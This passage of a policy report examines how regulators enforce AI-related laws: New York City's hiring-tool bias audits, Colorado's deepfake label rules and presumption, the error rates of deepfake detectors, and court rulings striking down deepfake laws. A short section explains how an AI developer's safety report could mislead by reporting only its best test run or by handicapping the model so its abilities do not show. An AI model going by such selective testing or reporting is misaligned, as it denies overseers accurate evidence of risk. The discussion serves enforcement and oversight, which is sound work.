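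Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. One continuous violation costs at most $547,500 a year in city fines, while a published audit could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. Discrimination lawyers often treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most favored group's as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that level, but audit firms interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below it. Several firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search.

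A later count found more audits but a similar pattern. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that nearly all of those companies use automated tools. Many of those tools may fall outside the law, which also covers only jobs connected to the city, but these exceptions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

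### How the city looked for violations

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints and received few. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, that the administration that passed the law had provided no new resources to fill that gap, and that the agency was taking an "education-first approach". It had worked with the city's technology office on the rules and met with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups.

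DCWP is much larger than the boards. It had 409 employees in May 2026, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026). That is nearly four times the size of California's campaign finance agency. But DCWP also licenses more than 45,000 businesses and enforces laws on wages, time off and consumer fraud, so its size is weak evidence of how much attention it gave a single hiring law.

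Few complaints could mean that most employers obeyed the law, or that applicants did not know when an employer broke it. Applicants are supposed to learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, so when an employer sends no notice, the people most likely to complain may not know about the tool. Someone who did suspect a violation would still need to know that the law exists and covers the tool.

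In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at three city agencies, read DCWP's procedures and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, to report violations. Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that sells bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account agrees with theirs on the main findings.

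Three quarters of the test calls never reached DCWP. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports the percentage but not the number of calls, and if the test was small, it could overstate the problem. Still, these callers knew what they wanted to report, so an ordinary applicant would probably have had more trouble. The agency's online instructions didn't explain how to file this kind of complaint, and the agency had not studied why it received so few.

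The auditors also repeated a DCWP review of bias audits from 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, their data and methods, and whether the companies had posted them properly. One company could account for several of the 17, and nobody has established that all of them were breaches. The auditors may have read the law more strictly than DCWP did. But DCWP staff had skipped their formal procedure, the "Enforcement Workbook", and had not consulted the experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, though they could have.

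The choice of companies limits the review more than the disputed count does. DCWP relied on outsiders to find the 32 companies, taking them from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted bias audits. The review therefore excluded any employer that used a hiring tool but published nothing. The 17 possible violations suggest that many employers that had at least partly complied made mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how many others ignored the law.

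Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more. The Cornell researchers wrote in *Null Compliance* that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively. The state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempted it. The auditors are probably right. DCWP defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources, and the commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The agency had also reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints, though it relied on other people's lists.

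### The city's reply and what changed in 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to:

- clarify how to file a complaint, and track each complaint from intake to enforcement
- consult the technology office and review bias audits more carefully
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
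- interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools

These changes should help the agency handle the cases that reach it. However, it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors identified, although it may still review some. The first two refusals weaken its claim about widespread noncompliance, because an agency that depends on complaints and does not ask why they are rare would see little evidence either way.

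DCWP has since gained money, staff and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city plans to add 181 posts by fiscal 2029. WilmerHale, which advises companies on such investigations, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and tells clients to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The agency's new Research and Analytics Division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

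The DoorDash recovery shows that a local agency can find large violations by analyzing data. Wage cases suit this method because investigators can compare pay records with a legal minimum. Employers are unlikely to keep an equally clear record of how much a manager relied on a software score. Analysts could still compare job postings, vendors' customer lists and posted audits to decide which employers to question first.

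It is less clear how much of this new capacity will go to Local Law 144. In his May budget testimony, Levine described cases against delivery apps, restaurant franchises, employment agencies and a used car dealer, but did not mention the hiring law. He said the first new posts would go toward implementing major new laws. By August the agency's web page, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, had a section on which breaches people can report. If the section is new, it would meet one of the auditors' criticisms. In the autumn Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

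### Half of Texas's contractor forms name nobody

New York leaves employers to decide whether they have anything to disclose. Texas does much the same with Form 1295, the disclosure form for government contractors. The one effective provision of the 2015 law behind the form bars a public body from signing a contract until the business has submitted it. Businesses therefore file more than 130,000 forms a year, but about half name nobody.

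The Texas Ethics Commission has good reason to suspect that many of these businesses are breaking the law, since a business normally has owners or officers. But some blank forms may be correct, and no agency has the authority to find out which. A blank form in Texas is nearly as ambiguous as a missing bias audit in New York, although Texas at least knows which businesses have filed and has a document from each.

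Finding suspicious forms is easy, because simple software could pick out the roughly 65,000 blank ones almost instantly. The commission has suggested that the legislature either give it authority over the form or let private parties sue. With that authority, it would have about 90 suspicious forms for every complaint it now receives, and the same five enforcement lawyers. It could not investigate them all, but it could investigate a few hundred chosen at random to estimate what share of the blanks are false. Doing so might also deter some businesses from leaving the form empty.

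Self-reporting can work better than this. San Francisco got nearly all of its officials to file statements of their economic interests because staff knew who had to file, the mayor's office pressed officials to do so, and the commission could open cases against those who refused. That rate doesn't measure whether the filings were accurate. For AI rules, the equivalent first step would be a list of the employers or developers the law covers, which New York City does not have for hiring tools. Requiring every employer to state whether it uses such a tool would help create that list, but the Texas forms suggest that many would answer "none" if nobody could check.

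Governments have similar trouble when they ask their own offices about AI. City & State (2026) reported that the state comptroller also examined New York City's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A spokesperson for the city's technology office responded that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that count does not show how many the agencies left out.

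## Proving that a technical rule was broken

Once a board opens a case, its staff have to prove what happened. When the charge is a late report, the proof is a date in the board's own records. Proof that someone broke a technical AI rule is more often a file or a log that belongs to the respondent, or to a software company that nobody has accused of anything. How hard it is to get and read depends on the fact at issue:

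| What the enforcer must prove | Main evidence | Who holds it | Skill needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label is missing or too small | The advertisement as voters saw it | Anyone who saved a copy | Measuring text and time |
| AI made or altered the content | Original footage, editing files, AI account records, detector results | The maker, its contractors, the AI company | Digital forensics and some statistics |
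| A bias audit's figures are wrong | One record for every applicant | The employer, the tool's vendor, partly the auditor | Matching databases, knowledge of hiring |
| A developer's safety document is false | Test logs, results, internal messages | The developer | Machine learning |

### Missing and undersized labels

Colorado's deepfake law is unusually exact about labels, which makes it easier to enforce. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* bans knowingly or recklessly distributing a deepfake of a candidate without a required disclosure in the 60 days before a primary or the 90 days before a general election. The disclosure must state that someone has edited the material and that it "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Its text must be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. The line naming who paid for an advertisement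 needs to be only 15 percent of the largest size, or eight-point type, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2024). A spoken disclosure must come at the beginning and end of a recording, and at least once a minute if the recording lasts more than two minutes.

An agency can check most of this with a saved copy, a ruler and a stopwatch. In August 2026 a Colorado state senator complained about a think tank's 45-second video that showed her as a grocery cashier refusing to give change. *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a small label appeared for about three seconds and read "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" The label disclosed that AI had made the video, but neither its wording nor its size matched the statute. The complaint still failed because a hearing officer found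 that the video was parody and satire, which the law exempts (*Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute*, Focal News, 2026).

The Code of Colorado Regulations' *Complaints filed under section 1-45-111.7, C.R.S* (2024) allows a hearing officer to accept "substantial compliance" with the label requirements. It doesn't set a percentage that counts as compliance, so a label at 90 percent of the required size might pass.

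To check the file's metadata, which must name the AI tool and repeat the disclosure, an investigator would need the original file from the advertiser. Some platforms, including X, strip metadata from uploaded files, so a copy saved from one of them does not show what the advertiser included.

### Showing that AI made the content

When an advertisement has no label, the enforcer has to show that it needed one. In Colorado that means proving that generative AI substantially created or modified the content, and that this changed the meaning a reasonable person would take from it. The law excludes minimal edits, so a campaign that used AI to brighten a photograph of its opponent has not made a deepfake.

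The change of meaning is often the easier part to prove. The candidate can swear that the event never happened, and staff can look for the original footage or check where the candidate was that day. Colorado's enforcers also need evidence that the distributor knew the scene was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. They are more likely to find that evidence in messages between a campaign and its consultant.

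The best evidence of AI use is the maker's editing project, AI prompts and invoice for the work. If the maker won't hand these over, an investigator has to work from the finished file, usually with detection software.

### How well detection tools work

A detection tool estimates how likely it is that AI made a file. Its catch rate is the share of AI-made files it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine files it flags by mistake. Vendors tend to advertise accuracy instead, the share of all answers that are right, which depends heavily on the mix of files in the test. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen for difficulty. A program that called every image fake would have been 79 percent accurate on that set.

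Detection tools did poorly in the largest recent test on images that people had actually shared. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six tools on about 21,700 images from X that had drawn warnings from the platform's volunteer fact-checkers. Half were AI-made and half were genuine pictures with misleading captions. The tools caught between 41 and 70 percent of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged between 15 and 31 percent of the genuine ones. The tool that caught the most also raised the most false alarms. Catch rates fell as image generators improved. A specialized detector called RINE caught 75 percent of the AI-made images from early 2023 but only 39 percent of those from late 2025. Some of the measured error may come from the labels, since software sorted the images into categories and a manual check agreed with it about nine times in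 ten.

Paid tools do better on still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial detectors on 232 political images from social media, and the best, Reality Defender, classified 93.5 percent correctly. Only three commercial tools in the study handled video, and on 173 political videos all three were less accurate than a program that called every video fake.

Hive, another commercial service, did very well in one test and badly in others. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested it on 200 photographs and 200 images attributed to a new OpenAI generator. Hive caught 84 percent of the AI images and flagged none of the photographs. However, the photographs date from 2004 to 2014, before AI retouching became common.

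Detection tools have the most trouble with retouched and partly altered pictures, for which a legal definition also matters most. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five tools on 15 genuine news photographs of the Iran war for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The tools wrongly called the photographs AI-made 13 percent of the time, and one tool did so for six of the 15. The testers then used AI to touch up the lighting and background of each photograph. Depending on the tool, between 27 and 93 percent of the edited pictures were labeled AI-made. That label is in a sense correct, but the edits would probably be too minor to count under Colorado's definition.

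Hive and another service, Sightengine, raised no false alarms on the untouched photographs. They were also the worst at spotting photographs that the testers had altered with AI to change their meaning, and Sightengine caught only five of 15. A real photograph with one false detail is an obvious way to attack a candidate. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Most of these tools also missed AI edits to real pictures, and the newspaper found them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for definitive rulings. The tools did better with audio, although some missed AI-made voices. That is somewhat encouraging for Louisiana's ethics board, which has to enforce a rule on cloned voices in campaign calls.

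Detection remains weakest for video. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, generated 16,056 clips of wars, disasters and other crises from real opening frames. Seven conventional detectors did about as well as guessing. AI models trained to recognize generated video caught 46 percent of the clips on average, but only 1.4 percent after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing them on social media. Nobody had actually shared the clips, so the size of the drop depends on how realistic the simulation was. Lin and colleagues found that further compression and blurring made little difference to most of the detectors they tested, probably because the test files had already been through social media.

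Laboratory tests of deepfake detectors are a poor guide for a board. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) found that freely available detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on the usual measure of separating fakes from genuine files when tested on a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024 than on the datasets their developers had used. The best commercial tool was 82 percent accurate on the collection's images, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025). *Déjà VAE* (November 2026) showed that another widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform outside the laboratory.

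### How many flagged advertisements would be genuine

Even a fairly good tool can produce mostly wrong accusations if few of the files it checks are AI-made. The share that are AI-made is called the base rate. Suppose a board screens 1,000 political advertisements with GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was the most accurate of the six tools on the images from X. It caught 55 percent of AI-made images and flagged 15.06 percent of genuine ones. If 100 of the advertisements are AI-made, it flags 55 of them. It also flags 15.06 percent of the 900 genuine ones, or about 136. Of the 191 flagged advertisements, 71 percent would be genuine. The result changes with the base rate:

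| AI-made advertisements among 1,000 | Flagged and AI-made | Flagged but genuine | Share of flagged advertisements that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 148 | 93% |
| 100 | 55 | 136 | 71% |
| 500 | 275 | 75 | 21% |

Hive's results in Ali's test would give far better numbers, but how much better is uncertain. Hive raised no false alarms on 200 photographs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.83 percent. At that rate, if 100 of the 1,000 advertisements were AI-made, Hive would flag 84 of them and about 16 genuine ones. If only 20 were AI-made, about half of the advertisements it flagged would be genuine.

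A board should therefore be wary of scanning every advertisement, and can put more trust in a tool when it already has a reason for suspicion. A candidate's sworn statement that a scene never happened makes the case more like those in the bottom row of the table. Requiring two tools to agree also helps. Ali ran four detectors and a watermark check on the same 400 images. Of the genuine photographs, 28 percent were flagged by at least one of the five, but only 2 percent by two or more. Requiring two flags lowered the share of fakes caught only from 98 percent to 91.5 percent. A small office could afford this precaution, though it would probably work less well on retouched photographs, which could mislead several tools in the same way.

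A false alarm can also help someone who is lying. A politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it, an advantage that law professors Chesney and Citron call the "liar's dividend". When Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video to refute rumors of his death, Hive rated it 96.9 percent likely to be AI-made, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Blachez and colleagues report that social media users then cited the score as proof that he had been killed. A candidate could likewise attach a mistaken score to a complaint about a genuine but embarrassing video.

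### Why missing metadata proves little

Some files come with evidence of their origin. Provenance metadata is a record, stored with a file, of where the file came from and how people have edited it. The main standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), adds a cryptographic signature that ties the record to the file. A watermark is a signal that the AI tool hides in the image or sound itself, where it can survive some copying. SynthID, Google's watermarking system, is the best known, and OpenAI now uses it too.

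Either kind of mark is good evidence that AI was involved. Ali's check found no SynthID watermark in any of the 200 genuine photographs. But the mark doesn't show whether AI invented the scene or only tidied the background, so the enforcer still has to prove that the meaning changed.

An investigator can learn much less from a missing mark than from one that is present. The maker may have used a tool that adds no mark or may have removed the mark, and platforms delete metadata without anyone intending to hide anything. X stripped the C2PA record from every AI image in Ali's sample. Watermarks last longer but also have limits. According to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, Google's checker recognizes only content from Google's tools and can fail after heavy compression or editing. EBU Spotlight also reports a case in which it missed a photograph of a screen showing an AI-made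 image.

Ali's figures show how weak this evidence can be. The check found no watermark in 164 of the 200 AI images and none in the 200 genuine photographs, so 45 percent of the images without a watermark were AI-made. An investigator who thought an image equally likely to be AI-made or genuine should hardly change that view on finding no watermark. Most of the AI images dated from before April 25, 2026, when watermarks first appeared in the sample. Of the 55 posted from that day on, 19 had no watermark, and the same calculation gives a 26 percent chance that an image without one is AI-made. Missing watermarks may become more informative as more companies add watermarks, but an advertiser can still choose a generator that doesn't.

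A Microsoft study of provenance records, watermarks and digital fingerprints similarly found that no single technology reliably separates AI-made from authentic material, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026).

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's answer to this difficulty is to ask the person who distributed the advertisement. Rule 25.1, in force since November 2024, creates a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the enforcer may treat as true until the accused party produces evidence against it. It works in this order:

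1. Someone files a complaint with the secretary of state's office. It must name both the complainant and the accused and make a plausible case, and staff may reject it if it doesn't identify both, under a separate rule in the Code of Colorado Regulations.
2. The elections division reviews the complaint and decides whether it alleges a potential violation of the deepfake law.
3. The respondent has a chance to explain how the communication came about. If the respondent gives no "substantial evidence" of how someone created or modified it, the division presumes that generative AI did so.
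4. The presumption counts as enough information for the division to file an administrative complaint, a formal charge, with a hearing officer.
5. The respondent can rebut the presumption during that process. In any event it ends once the respondent has appeared and answered the complaint at a hearing.

The rule saves the division a good deal of work at the start of a case because staff don't need a detector or an expert witness to file a charge. The respondent, who is more likely to have the editing files, has the duty to explain. Respondents can't stop the case by staying silent, even if nobody can prove from the outside which software made the video. If the respondent never appears at the hearing, the presumption stands under the text of the rule.

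The rule helps much less against a respondent who contests the case. Once the respondent answers at the hearing, the division has to prove AI use with its own evidence, and it may have collected very little because the presumption had made that unnecessary. A well-funded campaign with a lawyer will presumably appear and answer. A respondent who gives a detailed but false account of how a video was made may avoid the presumption altogether, and staff then need some way to test that account.

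The presumption also does not cover the rest of the violation. The division must still establish that the scene falsely depicts a candidate, that AI changed its meaning, that the distributor knew or recklessly ignored the truth, that the scene appeared within the legal period, and that the label was inadequate. In the cashier video case, the label had already disclosed the use of AI, and the outcome depended on whether the video was satire.

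People often share videos they did not make, and letting the presumption lapse at a hearing protects them. Someone who reposted a genuine clip from an unknown source would have no production files to offer, and could lose for lack of them if the presumption continued. The rule does not help when nobody can identify a video's distributor, because there is no respondent to question.

### Checking the figures in a bias audit

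A bias audit is a different problem because the company has already published numbers, and the agency has to check whether they are right. The central number in an audit under New York City's hiring law is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a hiring tool selects 120 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 12 percent and 20 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.12 divided by 0.20, or 0.60. That is well below four-fifths (0.80), the line lawyers treat as a warning sign.

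Now suppose the auditor never receives the records of 300 women whom the tool rejected. The audit counts 120 selections among 700 women, a rate of 17.1 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.86. Omitting only 250 would bring it to exactly 0.80. The arithmetic in the published audit would be correct, so an inspector who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

Missing records distort the ratio only when they affect the groups unevenly. If the auditor also had no records of 300 rejected men, the rates would be 17.1 and 28.6 percent and the ratio would return to 0.60. An inspector therefore has to learn how many applicants are missing and who they were. This requires the employer's full list of applications for the period, the tool's log of everyone it assessed, and the file that the auditor analyzed. If the employer received 2,000 applications and the auditor analyzed 1,700, the inspector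 can match the auditor's file against the employer's list, identify the missing 300, and sort them by sex and outcome.

Matching lists is ordinary database work, but deciding whether an omission was proper takes some knowledge of hiring. Applicants who withdrew before the tool assessed them do not belong in the calculation, because the tool did not reject them. Applicants who declined to state their sex are harder to handle. Suppose the 300 missing people were all rejected and their sex is unknown. If they were all women, the impact ratio for women would be 0.60. If they were all men, the men's rate would fall to 15.4 percent and men would become the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.90. The inspector could show that the audit left out a large group but could not prove what the right ratio was.

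An audit can leave out applicants for innocent reasons, since companies delete old applications and vendors often keep incomplete records. The auditor may not know that anyone is missing, because auditors see only the data that the employer or vendor supplies. An independent auditor's signature is therefore weak evidence that the figures cover everyone. Because New York City's law sets no passing mark, the enforcer has to prove that the audit itself was defective, whatever its result.

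### Testing the truth of a safety document

The hardest case is a document in which an AI developer describes how it tests its models and controls the risks, as Illinois's new law requires. Some statements in it can be checked much like a filing date. If a company writes that it tested a model before release, a dated log would show whether it did. A statement about the test's result is harder to check, and a judgment that the remaining risk is "low" may be impossible to prove false unless internal messages show that the people who wrote it believed otherwise.

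Test results, like bias audits, can be accurate and still mislead by omission. A company might report that 50 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model all failed. If the model gives such instructions 5 percent of the time, the chance that all 50 attempts fail is about 8 percent (0.95 to the 50th power). But if staff ran the same 50-attempt test ten times and reported only the best run, the chance of having at least one clean run to report would be about 55 percent.

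To check a company's report of its AI tests, an investigator needs the log of every run, including the ones the company left out. The log also has to identify the version of the model in each run, since a developer may test an early version and release a later one with different abilities. The investigator also needs someone who can tell a fair test from one that made the model's abilities unlikely to show, for example by giving it too little time or withholding tools that a real user would have. Rerunning the test would give better evidence, but it requires access to the same version of the model and enough computing power. A campaign board has no one who could do this work, and a state attorney general's office would probably have to hire outside experts.

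### Records that belong to someone else

In all but the simplest cases, then, the enforcer depends on private records, and the law does not always give it power over whoever holds them. Colorado's deepfake law does not apply to the company that supplied the AI tool, or to online services for content that other people post. That is reasonable, since neither chose to make the advertisement, but the AI company's logs might show who typed the prompt and when. The elections division can treat the company only as a possible witness, and the company may well be in another state.

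Colorado has a separate rule for destroyed records. A respondent who receives a complaint and then fails to keep relevant records of contributions, spending or other reportable activity may face an adverse inference, meaning that the hearing officer may assume the lost records would have proved the disputed fact. The presumption about AI use ends when the respondent answers at a hearing, but this inference does not automatically end then. The rule seems to cover an invoice for a video. It is less certain to cover the editing files, because state law does not require a campaign to report how it edited a video. The rule does not cover files deleted before the complaint arrived.

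Texas's ethics commission has a weaker starting point because it needs a formal complaint before it can ask for records. New York City's consumer agency has promised to request demonstrations of hiring tools, which would show what scores a tool produces, but the agency would still need applicant records to check a published ratio.

Legal power to demand records is also of limited use to an office that doesn't know what to ask for. A subpoena for "all safety tests" could lead to a long legal dispute or produce millions of files that nobody on the staff can interpret. A useful demand specifies the model version, the test and the dates, which an outsider is likely to learn only from the company's own documents or from an employee who is willing to talk.

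## The first complaints about AI campaign advertisements

In the first cases under state deepfake laws, hardly anyone disputed that AI had made the advertisements. Some makers had disclosed it in a label, and other advertisements used pictures too strange to pass for photographs. The two sides argued instead about whether the advertisements were satire and, in several states, whether the government could regulate them at all.

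Complaints were rare compared with the amount of advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements nationwide through October 11, 2026, that cost $137 million (Santos, 2026, *Scoop*). The project's co-director says this is almost certainly an undercount. Michigan had received one campaign finance complaint about AI advertising by mid-July (Hermani, 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*). In Colorado, neither the secretary of state nor the attorney general had received any by September 2024 (Toomer, 2024). The first complaint filed there within the legal period came almost two years later. These figures don't show how many advertisers broke the law, since many of the 220 advertisements may have carried a label or run where no state required one.

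### Colorado's cashier video

Proposition NN, on Colorado's November 2026 ballot, asked voters to let the state keep tax revenue it would otherwise have to refund and spend the money on public education. Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator, sponsored the bill that put the measure on the ballot, and the Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed the measure. In April, Kipp rejected Republican senators' claim that the plan was a tax increase. The institute made its video in response, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Colorado state lawmaker files complaint over a deepfake video*, and released it in June. In the video, an AI-generated Kipp tells a grocery customer that the store is keeping all change to fund education, and a narrator then attacks the proposition.

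Although the video was about a ballot measure, Colorado's law protected Kipp as a candidate. The Code of Colorado Regulations counts current officeholders as candidates, so the law would have covered her even if she had not been running. She filed her complaint on the first day of the 90-day period before the general election, when the video was still online.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the complaint |
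|---|---|---|
| August 5 | Kipp complains to the secretary of state's office | 0 |
| August 19 | The office decides to investigate | 14 |
| September 18 | Deadline for the investigation | 44 |
| November 3 | Voters approve Proposition NN | 90 |
| November 25 | Focal News reports that a hearing officer has dismissed the complaint | 112 |

The investigation was quick for this office. The Elections Division took 188 days to start investigating a September 2025 complaint that Senator Michael Bennet's Senate committee had improperly paid for travel connected to his campaign for governor, according to The Denver Gazette's *Bennet campaign finance case delayed again as Colorado Elections Division amends complaint* (2026). The public hearing in that case was delayed past the June 30 primary. Kipp's complaint waited only two weeks, and the division took up the case against the institute in September.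 Most of the remaining time, around two months, went to the hearing and the decision.

The video was labeled as AI-generated, so the division did not need a detection tool or Colorado's presumption that generative AI made the material. The division wrote in its filing that deepfakes "sow confusion and distrust in government and media" and that the institute had failed to include the clear disclaimer the law requires. Focal News reports that the hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed with the division about the disclaimer. Its small type and short time on screen were easy to measure.

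The division lost because the law exempts satire and parody. The statute doesn't define either word, so Cowles had to decide what they cover. The division argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody any identifiable statement or action of Kipp's. The institute's lawyer, David Lane, replied that no reasonable person would think the events in the video had happened.

The division's first argument was weak, because political satire usually argues for something, as a cartoon against a tax does. The second was better, since a parody normally imitates something the audience can recognize. But Kipp had spoken publicly about the same refunds two months before the video appeared, and the joke about withheld change makes little sense without that debate. Voters are also unlikely to believe that a senator was working a supermarket checkout. Cowles's decision seems reasonable on these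 facts, although another hearing officer could interpret the terms differently as long as the statute leaves them undefined.

Nobody can refile the complaint. Two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review when Cowles dismissed Kipp's.

Even a ruling in Kipp's favor would have come after the vote, and it would not have addressed her main objection. She called it "disturbing and wrong" to make an AI video of someone without their consent, but Colorado's law doesn't require consent, so a correctly labeled video could have shown the same scene.

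### Satire complaints in Montana and Vermont

Montana's campaign regulator reached the same conclusion about satire without a hearing. Former legislator Dan Bartel runs the political committee Accountability in State Government, which mailed voters AI-generated pictures criticizing legislators' votes. In the pictures, some legislators wore oversized pronoun buttons and money flowed from a gasoline pump. Opponents filed three complaints with the state's Commissioner of Political Practices under a law that restricts certain AI-generated political communications in the 60 days before voting begins.

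The commissioner's office accepted the complaints and kept them open for months. Bartel sued in May 2026. On August 20, the day before a federal judge was due to hear Bartel's request to suspend the law, Commissioner Christopher Gallus told the court that the pictures were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. He wrote that "further factual development is not necessary", according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026).

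The institute, which represents Bartel, accuses the state of dropping the complaints to avoid a ruling. The timing makes that plausible, though the office may have been busy and turned to the complaints only when the lawsuit forced it to. Technology did not cause the delay, because if the pictures alone were enough to decide the cases in August, they would have been enough on the day the complaints arrived. In the meantime, Bartel's committee faced a law with civil and criminal penalties, and its political opponents had put it in that position just by filing complaints.

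Despite the promised dismissals, federal judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee in September (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). She found that Montana's restrictions likely violate the First Amendment (Ibrahim 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). "Likely" is the standard for an early ruling of this kind, so the final judgment could differ.

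In Vermont, a judge stepped in even earlier, blocking the attorney general's investigation of a content creator over a satirical AI video about a Democratic candidate, according to Charles (2026), in *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate*. Charles writes for Townhall, a conservative outlet that is openly hostile to the attorney general. Still, the case suggests that an enforcer can lose before gathering any evidence, in which case better forensic skills would not help.

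### Why judges have blocked these laws

The First Amendment allows some regulation of political advertising. But when a law singles out speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test they have. The state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive law would achieve the same purpose.

The leading case began when Christopher Kohls made an AI-generated parody video of Kamala Harris during the 2024 presidential campaign and Elon Musk reposted it on X. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". Kohls sued that September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. One of the laws he challenged, AB 2839, let people sue social media users who posted or reposted certain deceptive election content. It permitted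 satirical deepfakes only if they were labeled.

Judge John Mendez suspended that law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. In the first ruling, he accepted that people have good reason to fear manipulated media, but wrote that this fear did not entitle lawmakers to override the long American tradition of mocking politicians. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Federal judge rules deepfakes are protected under First Amendment* (2024) quotes the passage.

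In the case that led to the final ruling, *Kohls v Bonta*, California had argued that it was policing fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez found that the law reached well beyond fraud and discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, so strict scrutiny applied. He agreed that protecting elections from political deepfakes was a compelling interest, but found that the law was not the least restrictive way to serve it. He also found the law too vague, which is a separate problem because people have to be able to tell what a law forbids. He considered keeping the parts that might have stood alone, but found that they covered too little of the problem to be justified.

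Mendez accepted the state's interest as compelling, which left room for a narrower law. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) reports that he also objected that the law compelled speech as well as censoring it. Most states with election deepfake laws rely on labels, which are compelled speech. Those laws are probably safer than AB 2839 when they apply only to paid advertising by political committees, because the Supreme Court has upheld rules that make advertisers say who paid. They are much harder to defend when they require private people to label jokes.

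Mendez struck down the other California law, AB 2655, under Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He declined to rule on free speech in that case, according to The Daily Signal's *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*. A state will therefore have trouble ordering a platform to remove a fake video. It has to pursue the person who posted the video, whom it may not be able to identify.

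Judge Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026. The Washington Times (2026), citing the group that represented the plaintiffs, reported that the law exempted broadcasters and cable operators but that legislators refused to exempt parody and satire. The plaintiffs included the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, a Honolulu resident who planned to post AI-generated images of the governor, Josh Green, including one in which he held a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels". The lack of an exemption for satire made O'Brien's case easy to present. The ruling left her free to post the images, according to AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes*.

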